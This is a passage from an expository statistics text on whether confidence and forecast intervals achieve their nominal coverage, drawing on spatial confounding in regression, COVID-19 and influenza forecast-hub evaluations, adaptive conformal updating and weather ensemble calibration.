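Using a single neighbour's response for each target is no longer enough, because the theory behind the new intervals needs an estimate that converges to the true coefficient. The paper's counterexample has two targets, at −0.5 and 0.5 on a line. The covariate is the position $s$, the expected response is $s^2$, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the regression has no intercept. The true coefficient is 0. With one neighbour per target, the estimate is the difference between two noisy responses, so its standard deviation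 stays near 1.4 however dense the data become. Ordinary least squares on data spread evenly from −0.75 to 1 converges, but to 0.36. The new estimator averages over more neighbours as data accumulate near the targets, which removes the noise without using points too far away.

Burt and colleagues tested the method on binary outcomes, with 10,000 data points and 250 simulated data sets per setting. Its coverage was at least 95% in every setting. Ordinary, sandwich and weighted logistic regression often fell far short, and all three had 0% coverage in some settings where the targets lay outside the area of the data. Many of their intervals also lay entirely on the wrong side of zero, so an analyst would have confidently reported an association in the wrong direction. The new intervals never did this, but they were wider and detected fewer real associations. The guarantee assumes that data eventually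 surround every target. In the tests with targets outside the area of the data, the method relied on $L$, which they had set to its true value.

### When the covariate and the unmeasured causes share a pattern

A coefficient can also be wrong when data and targets are in the same places. A common spatial regression is

$$y_i=\beta x_i+\eta_i+\varepsilon_i ,$$

where $\eta_i$ is a spatial random effect, a smooth surface that stands for unmeasured causes. If the covariate $x$ also varies smoothly, it competes with $\eta$ to explain the same pattern in the data. Adding $\eta$ can then change the estimate of $\beta$ drastically and make its interval much wider. Statisticians call this problem spatial confounding.

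The standard example is stomach cancer in 194 Slovenian municipalities. *Restricted Spatial Regression Methods* (Khan and Calder, 2019) reports that a model without a spatial term gives socioeconomic status a coefficient of −0.137, with a 95% interval from −0.175 to −0.098. With a spatial effect that ties each municipality to its neighbours, the coefficient is −0.018 and the interval runs from −0.096 to 0.065. This interval includes zero, so the association is no longer clear.

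Reich, Hodges and Zadnik analysed these data in 2006 and thought the spatial model was at fault. They reasoned that an analyst interested in $\beta$ adds $\eta$ only to account for correlated residuals when calculating uncertainty, so $\eta$ should not change the estimate. They also thought the overlap between $\eta$ and $x$ inflated the variance. Their remedy, restricted spatial regression, forces the spatial effect to be uncorrelated with the covariates, which makes the estimate equal to the non-spatial model's. They expected the interval to be wider than the non-spatial model's, because clustered observations carry less information, but narrower than the full spatial model's.

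Khan and Calder proved that the restricted model usually has a smaller posterior variance than the model with no spatial term at all. The reason is visible in the error of the least-squares estimate. For a single covariate with mean zero,

$$\hat\beta-\beta=\frac{\sum_i x_i\eta_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}+\frac{\sum_i x_i\varepsilon_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

The restriction removes the part of $\eta$ that is collinear with $x$, which is the only part that affects the estimate of $\beta$. The rest of $\eta$ stays in the model and accounts for some of the residual variation, which lowers the estimated noise variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior variance of $\beta$ is the expected value of $\sigma^2$ divided by $\sum_i x_i^2$, so the interval narrows. If the restricted effect accounts for half of the residual variance, the interval is 0.71 times as wide as the non-spatial one.

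Khan and Calder compare this with adding made-up predictors that are uncorrelated with $x$ to a regression. The estimate stays the same while the residuals shrink, so $x$ looks more and more significant. They added restricted spatial patterns one at a time to a model of average SAT scores in 48 American states. The posterior variances tended to fall as they added patterns, and were always below those of the non-spatial model.

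They then simulated 1,000 data sets on the map of the 48 states under each of three assumptions about the truth. Coverage of 95% credible intervals for $\beta$ was:

| Fitted model | No spatial effect in the data | Spatial effect uncorrelated with the covariate | Unrestricted spatial effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spatial term | 94.4% | 98.5% | 84.6% |
| Restricted spatial effect | 93.1% | 93.8% | 72.5% |
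| Unrestricted spatial effect | 97.0% | 99.4% | 95.3% |

The restricted interval never contained the true coefficient in a data set where the non-spatial interval missed it. In the middle column, the restricted model does better than Khan and Calder suggest. Its assumption holds there, and its coverage of 93.8% is within sampling error of the nominal level, while the other two models' intervals are too wide. But in a similar simulation with two covariates, its coverage under the same assumption was only 90.9%. The simulations also included a covariate with no effect. When the fitted model omitted a different covariate that was spatially patterned, the restricted interval for the covariate with no effect wrongly excluded zero in 80% of data sets, compared with 14% for the non-spatial model and 4% for the unrestricted one.

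The two simpler models, non-spatial and restricted, did worse on count data, such as cancer cases. On the map of Slovenia, with 100 data sets per setting, their intervals covered the true coefficient 14% to 33% of the time, compared with 97% to 98% for the unrestricted model. However, the unrestricted model rarely detects an effect as small as the one estimated for Slovenia.

Pim, Prates and Carvalho (2026), in *Spatial Confounding*, a review of two decades of this work, report that most recent accounts accept the case against the restriction. Bradley dissented in 2024, arguing that the critics treat two different coefficients as the same. On this view, the restricted model estimates $\beta$ plus the part of $\eta$ that runs along $x$, and an analyst can convert the result back into that of the ordinary spatial model. The argument is sound for this combined quantity, since the estimate differs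 from it only by the noise term and the restricted interval therefore has about the right width. But the combined quantity mixes the covariate's association with that of unmeasured causes, and people who report a coefficient for poverty or pollution usually want to separate them.

The generalised least-squares intervals in the tree-cover study came from a restricted model of this kind, so their 0% coverage in simulation is not evidence against the unrestricted version.

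### Four remedies and what they cost

A small example shows how the methods compare. Suppose there are 200 areas and a covariate with variance 1, of which 0.9 varies smoothly over the map and 0.1 differs from one area to the next. An unmeasured cause varies only smoothly, has a standard deviation of 0.5, and has a correlation of 0.3 with the covariate. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. If only the noise changes between repetitions, the results are approximately these:

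| Analysis | Bias | Interval extends either side | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spatial term | 0.15 | 0.15 | 52% |
| Restricted spatial effect | 0.15 | 0.14 | 44% |
| Unrestricted spatial effect | 0.08 | 0.32 | 97% |
| Local variation only | 0 | 0.44 | 95% |

The unrestricted model keeps some bias because it smooths the spatial effect to avoid overfitting. Pim and colleagues describe a formula by Dupont, Marques and Kneib that makes this explicit. In the example it reduces to

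$$\text{bias}=\frac{0.15\,w}{0.1+0.9\,w},$$

where $w$ measures how strongly the model smooths. At $w=1$ the spatial effect is flat and the bias is that of the non-spatial model. At $w=0$ the effect can follow any smooth pattern and the bias vanishes. The table uses $w=0.1$. Coverage is good there partly because the interval is more than twice as wide as the non-spatial one.

Spatial+ fits a smooth surface to the covariate $x$ and replaces $x$ with the residuals in a regression that still includes a spatial effect. The last row of the table shows this method at its best. Its interval is nearly three times as wide as the non-spatial one because nine-tenths of the covariate's variance has been discarded. Urdangarin, Goicoa and Ugarte (2022), in *Evaluating recent methods to overcome spatial confounding*, found in simulations that spatial+ came closest to the true coefficient, although its standard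 errors could be too large. Standard errors that are too large make intervals cover the true value too often, which is safer than covering it too rarely but can hide real effects.

Spectral adjustment splits both variables into patterns of different spatial scales, lets the coefficient differ between scales, and takes the coefficient at the most local scale as the real effect. Prim, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Confounder Adjustment for Spatial Regression with Multiple Exposures and Outcomes*, apply this idea to social vulnerability and chronic disease in 10,149 postal areas of the southern United States. They assume that differences between nearby areas are unconfounded, which is weaker than assuming no unmeasured causes anywhere.

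Local comparisons are still biased if the unmeasured cause also varies locally. In the example above, if it had the same mix of smooth and local variation as the covariate, the local estimate would also have a bias of 0.15. Its coverage would be about 90% with 200 areas, because the interval is wide relative to the bias, and about 45% with 2,000. Neighbouring postal areas can differ in access to doctors as well as in poverty, so analysts need to justify the assumption that the unmeasured cause varies smoothly in each application.

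Standard errors robust to spatial correlation, which Timothy Conley introduced to economics in 1999, keep the least-squares estimate and change only its uncertainty. They extend the sandwich formula by adding the products of nearby errors. For one covariate with mean zero and residuals $e_i$,

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat\beta)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j K(d_{ij})\,x_ie_i\,x_je_j}{\big(\sum_i x_i^2\big)^2},$$

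where $K$ is 1 for points close together and 0, or close to it, for points far apart. Suppose many points lie along a line, and both the covariate and the errors have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours that fades by the same factor at each step. The usual 95% interval then covers the true coefficient 47% of the time. Counting pairs up to 5 steps apart raises coverage to 90%, up to 10 steps to 94%, and up to 20 steps to almost 95%. These are large-sample figures. With few points, the standard error is itself uncertain and coverage is lower, which is why Müller and Watson's spatial intervals replace 1.96 with a multiplier based on a benchmark model of the correlation.

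In the simulation with shifted targets, even an interval three times as wide would run only from 0.9 to 1.1 and would still miss 1.2. Robust standard errors are therefore suitable when the least squares estimate of a coefficient is unbiased but its usual standard error is too small.

On real data, outside knowledge occasionally provides a rough test. Pim and colleagues compared methods on county data from Pennsylvania about smoking and lung cancer, where the direction of the effect is not in doubt. The non-spatial model found a clear positive association. The ordinary spatial model reduced it so much that the interval may include zero, while the restricted model and spatial+ recovered it. In the Slovenian data, spatial+ shrank the coefficient for socioeconomic status almost to zero, but the restricted model kept it. Across the review's data sets, the restricted estimates mostly stayed close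 to the non-spatial ones. The restriction produces that agreement by design, so the agreement is not evidence that either estimate is right.

The review finds that researchers have focused on reducing bias and paid much less attention to uncertainty. The original version of spatial+ had no recommended way to compute an interval, but a later Bayesian version does. Several other methods rely on bootstrap resampling, which may not work well when observations are correlated. Datta and Stein showed in 2025 that if the covariate is much smoother than the unmeasured cause, no method can determine the coefficient, even with ever denser measurements of the same map.

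## Epidemic forecasts in the United States, 2020 to 2025

Unlike the true value of a regression coefficient, next week's count of reported COVID-19 cases soon becomes known, so anyone can check whether a forecast's interval contained it. In April 2020, a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts every week from dozens of universities, companies and individuals. Teams predicted weekly deaths, and from July 2020 also cases, one to four weeks ahead.

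Teams submitted 23 quantiles, from the 1st percentile to the 99th, for each prediction of deaths. Predictions of cases needed only seven. Many of the models were not Bayesian, but coverage means the same thing for their intervals.

The Hub combined the submissions into an ensemble forecast, which the CDC published. From late July 2020, each quantile of the ensemble was the median of the teams' values for that quantile. The Hub also ran a baseline model that used the previous week's count as its median prediction and set the width of its intervals from the size of past week-to-week changes.

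### The weighted interval score

The Hub compared teams by the weighted interval score, which extends the interval score to several nominal levels. For a forecast with median $m$ and $K$ central intervals at nominal levels $1-\alpha_1,\dots,1-\alpha_K$, it is

$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right),$$

and lower is better. The 23 quantiles make 11 intervals and a median, and the seven make three intervals and a median. The weight $\alpha_k/2$ cancels the factor $2/\alpha_k$ in the interval score, so missing an interval by one case adds one point to the sum at every level. Width costs less for the wider intervals, which have to be wide. If a forecast consists of a median alone, the score is the absolute error.

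Suppose a forecast has a median of 50 cases, a 50% interval from 40 to 60 and a 95% interval from 20 to 80, and 30 cases occur. The 50% interval has a score of $20+4\times10=60$. The 95% interval contains the outcome, so its score is its width, which is also 60. The weighted interval score is then $(10+15+1.5)/2.5=10.6$ cases.

The score is in units of cases or deaths, so large states and weeks with high counts dominate any average of it. Evaluations therefore usually report a relative score, in which the baseline scores 1 and better forecasts score lower.

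### Case forecasts failed when cases rose

In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts that 24 teams made between July 2020 and December 2021, about 97% of them for counties. Only one team's 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at all three scales (national, state and county), and other teams' coverage was as low as 23%. No team's 50% intervals covered more than 36% of outcomes at any scale, so those intervals were also too narrow or badly placed.

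The intervals missed most often while cases were rising. Coverage of 95% intervals fell below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, the ensemble's intervals missed in more than half of the states and territories even one week ahead. After further such failures, the CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, most locations' counts fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

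Lopez and colleagues assigned each week in each state to a phase, using estimates of the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. A week counted as increasing if this number had at least a 90% probability of exceeding 1. For nearly all teams, coverage was highest in the low periods between waves. Most teams predicted too few cases in the increasing phase and too many in the decreasing phase. The baseline always predicts a flat trend, which is wrong in both of these phases, but it scored better than most teams in both because its intervals were wider.

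When weeks are grouped by their outcomes, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks overconfident in the surprising weeks. For such a forecaster, 2.5% of outcomes fall above the 95% interval. All of these are in the tenth of weeks with the highest outcomes relative to the forecast, so coverage in that tenth is only 75%. Growth phases overlap with upward surprises, though the two are not the same, so some of the gap in coverage between phases must come from this selection. Selection cannot explain the low coverage over all phases together.

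The only well-calibrated team, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models using weights its members chose by hand each week. It stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so its intervals were not tested on the Delta and Omicron waves.

### Deaths were easier to forecast

Forecasts of deaths were much better calibrated. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. Across the 50 states, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered 90% of outcomes and its 50% intervals covered 53%. Individual models' 95% intervals covered between 31% and 93%.

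Death forecasts probably did better than case forecasts mainly because deaths follow cases by several weeks. A model can use a rise in cases to predict a rise in deaths, and nearly all of the individual models used case counts. Cases have no comparable early signal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the case forecasts, though, because the evaluation of deaths ended before Omicron arrived.

Even for deaths, the ensemble did poorly in some waves, which its average coverage does not show. Its intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes during selected waves in North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan, they covered at least 95%, but only because they were very wide, and the predictions there were first too low and then too high.

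The baseline's coverage was almost as good as the ensemble's, at 88% for 95% intervals and 51% for 50% intervals. But the ensemble's relative weighted interval score was 0.61, so its forecasts were 39% better by that measure. Whether a model beats the baseline can also depend on the measure. By the weighted interval score, 18 of the 28 models beat it, but Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, found that most of the models they tested on deaths in 2021 did worse than the baseline. They used a method designed for judging human experts, in which calibration counts for far more than narrow intervals, so it favours forecasters whose intervals are wide but well calibrated. Their calibration test also treats successive weeks as independent, which exaggerates the evidence against any model whose misses cluster in consecutive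 weeks.

### Bad weeks behind a good average

The clearest week-by-week record of coverage comes from influenza forecasts. The CDC has run FluSight, a forecasting collaboration, since 2013, and its teams have predicted weekly hospital admissions since early 2022. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* that the ensemble's one-week-ahead 95% intervals covered 85.8% of outcomes in 2022–23. Weekly coverage across states and territories ranged from 29% to 100%. For four-week-ahead forecasts, the lowest weekly coverage was 15%.

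Coverage was at least 90% in 64.5% of weeks and averaged 85.8% over the season, so it must have averaged between 60% and 78% in the remaining weeks. The worst one-week-ahead forecasts came in late November 2022, when admissions were rising towards an early and steep peak. From October to January, the only model with coverage above 80% was one based on human judgement.

A simple mixture of quiet weeks and surges gives almost the same average coverage. Suppose forecast errors have the assumed size in quiet weeks, which make up 80% of the total, and are three times as large in surges, which make up the other 20%. Coverage is then 95% in quiet weeks, 49% in surges and 85.7% overall. Making every interval 1.77 times as wide restores 95% coverage overall, but coverage is then 99.9% in quiet weeks and 75% in surges. A hospital deciding whether to open more beds would have intervals that are wider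 than necessary for most of the year and still too narrow during surges, when it has to decide.

The clustering also makes the average less certain. With 52 jurisdictions and about 31 weeks, the standard error of 95% coverage would be 0.5 points if outcomes were independent. It is 2.2 points if misses in the same week have a correlation of 0.3, and larger if misses also persist from one week to the next. The shortfall of 9 points is still too large to be chance, unless the dependence is much stronger than this.

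### Changing transmission is different from noise

Many epidemic models descend from the SIR model, which divides a population into the shares who are susceptible ($S$), infectious ($I$) and recovered ($R$). The infectious share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta SI-\gamma I,$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $\gamma$ the recovery rate. If $\beta$ is constant, infections rise to a single peak and then fall. But $\beta$ rises when a more contagious variant arrives or people start meeting indoors again, and falls when they grow cautious. A model that estimates $\beta$ from recent weeks and then holds it fixed will mostly continue the recent trend. Its intervals can also be narrow, because several weeks of data determine the past value of $\beta$ quite precisely.

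This error grows with the forecast horizon, whereas underestimated noise affects all horizons alike. Suppose the logarithm of weekly cases has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the weekly growth rate shifts each week by a random amount with standard deviation $\tau$. A forecaster knows the present level and growth rate but assumes that the rate will not change. A shift next week affects every later week too, so the shifts add up, and the error $h$ weeks ahead has variance

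$$\sigma^2+\tau^2\,(1^2+2^2+\dots+h^2).$$

The forecaster's intervals account only for $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are both 0.1, coverage falls quickly. The middle column gives the coverage if the growth rate is constant but the noise is 1.41 times as large as assumed.

| Weeks ahead | Noise underestimated | Growth rate changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 83% | 39% |
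| 4 | 83% | 28% |

The influenza ensemble's coverage in 2022–23 fell from 85.8% one week ahead to 81.6%, 78.8% and 77.9% at the longer horizons. The decline is much smaller than in the table because the teams' intervals widen with the horizon, though not enough to keep coverage from falling. But for most models of COVID-19 deaths, coverage hardly changed with the horizon.

The order of the misses is more informative about their cause. If a model underestimates noise, outcomes miss its intervals above and below at random. When transmission changes, outcomes lie above the intervals for several weeks while the epidemic grows, then below them as it declines, in many states at once. Both evaluations of COVID-19 forecasts found this sequence. Over a whole wave, the two kinds of miss can balance, and a histogram of PIT values would then have the same U shape as if the model had underestimated the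 noise. An analyst has to plot the misses over time to distinguish the two causes.

Only three of the 26 case models assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. The Hub had asked for forecasts that allowed for all possible changes, but most teams based theirs on some assumption about policy and behaviour. Assuming a change does not by itself ensure good coverage, since one of the three, UCLA-SuEIR, had the lowest coverage of all 28 models for deaths. The intervals need to include uncertainty about how transmission will change, which a single assumed path leaves out.

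### Comparing 50% intervals with 95% intervals

*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that the influenza ensemble's state-level 95% intervals covered 81.2% of outcomes in 2022–23, 92.1% in 2023–24 and 91.4% in 2024–25. The 2022–23 figure excludes most of that season's steep rise because scoring began after six weeks of forecasts.

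In the national forecasts for 2024–25, the 50% intervals were much too wide, covering 70.2% of outcomes, while the 95% intervals were slightly too narrow, covering 91.7%. If the distribution had the right shape and only its width were wrong, both intervals would be too wide or both too narrow.

As with the satellite temperatures, each coverage figure can be converted into the size of the errors relative to what the forecast allowed for. If errors are normal and centred on zero, 70.2% coverage of a 50% interval means that they were 0.65 times the expected size. Coverage of 91.7% for a 95% interval means 1.13 times. The same calculation for the other ensemble forecasts gives:

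| Ensemble forecast | 50% interval covers | 95% interval covers | Error size from 50% interval | Error size from 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, states, 2020–21 | 53% | 90% | 0.93 | 1.19 |
| Influenza, states, 2022–23 | 46.3% | 81.2% | 1.09 | 1.49 |
| Influenza, states, 2023–24 | 50.7% | 92.1% | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Influenza, states, 2024–25 | 61.3% | 91.4% | 0.78 | 1.14 |
| Influenza, nation, 2022–23 | 57.7% | 80.8% | 0.84 | 1.50 |
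| Influenza, nation, 2023–24 | 44.2% | 90.7% | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Influenza, nation, 2024–25 | 70.2% | 91.7% | 0.65 | 1.13 |

In the national forecasts for 2023–24, the 50% and 95% intervals imply the same error size, so making all the intervals about 16% wider would have corrected the coverage of both. In every other row, the 95% interval implies much larger errors than the 50% interval does. Errors were small in most weeks and very large in a few, as in the mixture of quiet weeks and surges. Widening every interval by the same factor cannot correct the coverage at both levels. The forecasts needed a narrower middle and longer tails, or intervals that became wider when a surge was likely.

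The national figures rest on very little data. The 2024–25 season had 84 forecasts, from 21 dates with four horizons each. The 50% intervals contained the outcome in 59 of them and the 95% intervals in 77. The seven misses of the 95% intervals, against an expected 4.2, are weak evidence that those intervals were too narrow, because even with 84 independent outcomes a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have at least seven misses about 13% of the time. The excess coverage of the 50% intervals is 3.7 standard errors if all 84 forecasts are independent, but only about 1.9 if each forecast date counts once. Successive dates are also related, and all of them fall in one influenza season. The same pattern appears across seasons and diseases, which is better evidence than any single row, though most unexpected changes in the states during a season also occur nationally.

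### A term for what the model leaves out

One remedy is to add a discrepancy term, a flexible component that stands for the systematic gap between a scientific model and the data. Osthus, Gattiker and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy*, added two such terms to an SIR model of the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness. For week $t$ of season $j$, the true share $\pi_{j,t}$ satisfies

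$$\operatorname{logit}(\pi_{j,t})=\operatorname{logit}(I_{j,t})+\mu_t+\delta_{j,t},$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $I_{j,t}$ comes from the SIR equations. The term $\mu_t$ is the same in every season and $\delta_{j,t}$ is particular to one.

The common term captures errors that the SIR model makes every year. In all 16 seasons studied, for example, the share of visits dropped from the last week of December to the following week, even when the season's peak was still to come. The SIR model produces only one peak, so it cannot reproduce this dip. Treating the dip as noise would widen the intervals in every week, but a term learned from past seasons can predict it.

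Osthus and colleagues forecast each season with a model fitted to the other 15 seasons and the weeks observed so far in the current one. The 95% posterior predictive intervals covered 89.4% of 8,064 outcomes. Coverage by season ranged from 55.6% to 100% and was lowest in the three seasons that least resembled the others. Without those three, overall coverage would have been 94.6%. That figure helps identify the source of the shortfall but is of little use for predicting future performance, since nobody knows at the start of a season whether it will be unusual.

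Coverage also varied with the time of year and was lowest, at 73.2%, for outcomes in week 20, around mid-February, when some seasons are still rising and others have been falling for weeks. Coverage fell from 96.4% for forecasts one week ahead to 84.3% for forecasts seven weeks ahead, then rose again at longer horizons because every season ends at a similar low level.

The paper reports no coverage figure for the same model without the discrepancy terms, so the gain from adding them is unknown. The full model had a better average score than all 14 entrants in the CDC's 2015–16 contest, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the terms. The model also didn't account for revisions to the data. In one week of that season, it gave zero probability to the epidemic's true start date because it treated a provisional count as final.

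If a discrepancy term is flexible enough to fit anything, the data can't separate it from the SIR curve, and forecasts may follow chance features of past seasons. Osthus and colleagues constrained its value at the end of the season and shrank its season-specific part towards zero. *Forecasting Influenza Hospitalizations Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Nonlinear Model with Discrepancy* (2024) likewise found that the term needs carefully chosen constraints and priors. The approach also assumes that the next season will resemble earlier ones, so it can't be used for a new pandemic.

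### Combining forecasts from several teams

An ensemble protects users from relying on a single team that is wrong, but taking the median at each quantile does little to correct overconfidence. Suppose three teams each predict a normal distribution with standard deviation 5, centred on 100, 130 and 160. The median of their quantiles gives a 95% interval from 120 to 140, which is the same as the middle team's and doesn't reflect the disagreement between the teams. An equal mixture of the three distributions would instead give an interval from about 93 to 167.

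Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this advantage of mixing in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. But one absurd forecast can ruin a mixture, and teams occasionally submitted one because of a software error or a sudden correction to the data. Such forecasts have little effect on a median, which is also why the median usually scored better than the mean of the teams' quantiles.

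They also tested trained ensembles, which give more weight to teams that have recently done well. Team $m$'s weight is proportional to $e^{-\theta\,\mathrm{rWIS}_m}$, where $\mathrm{rWIS}_m$ is its relative weighted interval score over the past 12 weeks. If $\theta$ is 0, all teams count equally, and larger values give more weight to the best teams. Each week, they chose the $\theta$ that gave the ensemble its best score over the same 12 weeks.

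From May 2021 to March 2022, training the ensemble's weights improved its forecasts of deaths but worsened its forecasts of cases. A few teams consistently predicted deaths well, and training gave them more weight. For cases, a team's skill could change within weeks. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it received a large weight. It then predicted continued growth as the wave was ending, so the ensemble relied on it most when its forecasts were worst. The same thing happened with JHUAPL-Bucky in the Omicron wave. Limiting each team's weight to about 0.3 considerably improved the case forecasts but slightly lowered the coverage of the 95% intervals.

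For influenza, training looks more promising. Frutos and colleagues tried six trained versions, based on medians or means and on the past two, four or six weeks. At the state level, every version had 95% coverage closer to 95% than the untrained ensemble in all three seasons:

| Season | Untrained | Six trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 81.2% | 81.5–88.4% |
| 2023–24 | 92.1% | 94.2–95.8% |
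| 2024–25 | 91.4% | 93.4–94.9% |

But the best version changed from season to season. The six-week median scored better than the untrained ensemble in the first two seasons, but worse in 2024–25, which had several peaks. Frutos and colleagues ran all the comparisons after the fact, and they still think the untrained median may be the safer choice until one trained version proves consistently better.

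### Adaptive conformal updating

Ordinary conformal prediction, which sets the width of intervals from past errors, assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. That fails when an epidemic changes course. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) drops the assumption and adjusts the nominal level after each outcome. To miss a share $\alpha$ of outcomes in the long run, the forecaster issues an interval with nominal level $1-\alpha_t$ at time $t$ and then updates

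$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the steps. With $\alpha=0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by $0.95\gamma$, which widens the next interval. A hit raises it by $0.05\gamma$, so 19 hits cancel one miss.

The rule limits the number of misses whatever the epidemic does. Adding up the updates over $T$ weeks gives

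$$\text{number of misses}=\alpha T+\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

When $\alpha_t$ is zero or less, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ never falls below $-\gamma$. If $\alpha_1=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the intervals can miss at most 3 times in 30 weeks, which guarantees at least 90% coverage. With $\gamma=0.01$, they can miss up to 7 times, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 77%.

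The guarantee can require very wide intervals. With a step size of $\gamma=0.05$ and normal errors, the first miss makes the next interval 54% wider. A second miss in a row makes the interval infinite for 19 weeks, which is most of an influenza season. Smaller steps avoid this, but the intervals then adapt too slowly. With $\gamma=0.01$, four misses in a row widen the interval by only 28%.

No choice of $\gamma$ helps in the first week of a surge, because the rule responds only to misses that have already happened. The delay is longer for forecasts further ahead. A forecaster who predicts four weeks ahead learns of the first miss four weeks after issuing the forecast, and has issued several more by then. In the autumn of 2022, national influenza admissions rose from about 1,000 a week to a peak of 26,600 in roughly two months. Intervals that started to widen halfway through that rise would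 have been widest around the peak or afterwards.

Later methods are designed to shorten the delay. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) proposes one and describes versions of two others. The first of these two scales its steps by the size of past corrections. The second runs many copies of the rule, started at different times, and favours those that have recently done best. It resembles a trained ensemble and may share its weakness at turning points, when recent success is a poor guide. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) illustrates the original rule with county election results, which lack the sustained growth and sudden reversals of an epidemic.

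To widen intervals before the first miss, a forecaster needs some sign that transmission is about to change. Ray and colleagues suggest letting the teams' weights depend on recent trends in cases, so that an ensemble could learn which models do well in each phase of a wave. Interval width could also depend on the phase. But this requires data from several waves, and the forecaster must estimate the current phase from incomplete data, which is hardest at a turning point.

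## Weather ensembles: forecasts that resemble one another too closely

Each weather forecast comes with an indication of how uncertain it is, which epidemic forecasts mostly lack. Forecasters run a model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. The members spread further apart when the weather is less predictable. The epidemic ensembles combined forecasts from rival teams, but the members of a weather ensemble usually come from one model, and forecasters treat them as samples from a predictive distribution. If 10 of 50 members have rain in Oslo on Friday, the ensemble gives a 20% chance of rain.

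The members of an ensemble often resemble one another more closely than they resemble the weather that follows. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, consider this almost inevitable. Errors enter a forecast through the starting conditions, the model's physics and its numerical methods. Most ensembles vary only some of these, and probably not by enough.

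The coverage check is the same whether or not an ensemble is Bayesian. In a Bayesian ensemble, the starting conditions would be draws from a posterior distribution for the current state of the atmosphere. Some weather centres instead pick disturbances that they expect to grow quickly, and in 2000 the University of Washington started one model from five different estimates of the current weather.

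### The range of a reliable ensemble

An ensemble is reliable if the outcome behaves like one more member, so that the $m$ members and the outcome are exchangeable. If we sort all $m+1$ values, the outcome is then equally likely to take any position. It lies outside the ensemble's range only if it comes first or last, so the range covers it with probability

$$1-\frac{2}{m+1}=\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

This is 66.7% for five members, 90.5% for 20 and 96.1% for 50. The range of 39 members is exactly a 95% interval.

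A rank histogram counts how often the outcome falls in each position among the ranked forecasts. It is the ensemble version of the PIT histogram, so a U shape usually means that the members are too close together. In the University of Washington's five-member ensemble, the range of the two-day forecasts contained only 29% of observed temperatures, when it should have contained two-thirds.

### Comparing spread with error

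Forecasters also compare the variance among the members, $S^2$, with the squared error of their mean, $\bar x$. Suppose that on a given day the members and the outcome $y$ are independent draws from a distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The ensemble mean then has variance $\sigma^2/m$ and the outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, so over many days

$$\mathbb E\big[(\bar x-y)^2\big]=\frac{m+1}{m}\,\mathbb E\big[S^2\big].$$

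The spread–skill ratio is the square root of the right side divided by the left. It should be 1. If errors are normal and the ensemble is large, a ratio of 0.8 means that 95% intervals cover about 88% of outcomes.

An average ratio of 1 doesn't show that the spread is larger on days when errors are larger. To test that, forecasters can plot squared error against ensemble variance, case by case, and look for a slope of 1. But a variance computed from a few members is noisy, and the noise flattens the slope even when the ensemble is perfect. Suppose the members are normally distributed and the true variance differs between days with a standard deviation of half its mean. The expected slope is then 0.29 with five members, 0.5 with 11 and 0.83 with 51. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) shows that this flattening is large enough to matter in forecasts several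 weeks ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and warns against taking a shallow slope as evidence of a bad model.

### Misleading histograms

Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warns that a U-shaped rank histogram may come from bias that changes with the situation. If a model has the right spread but is one standard deviation too cold in winter and one too warm in summer, about 8.5% of the year's outcomes lie above its 95% intervals and 8.5% below, which looks the same as too small a spread. Separate histograms for winter and summer would reveal the bias. Bias can also change over the course of an epidemic wave.

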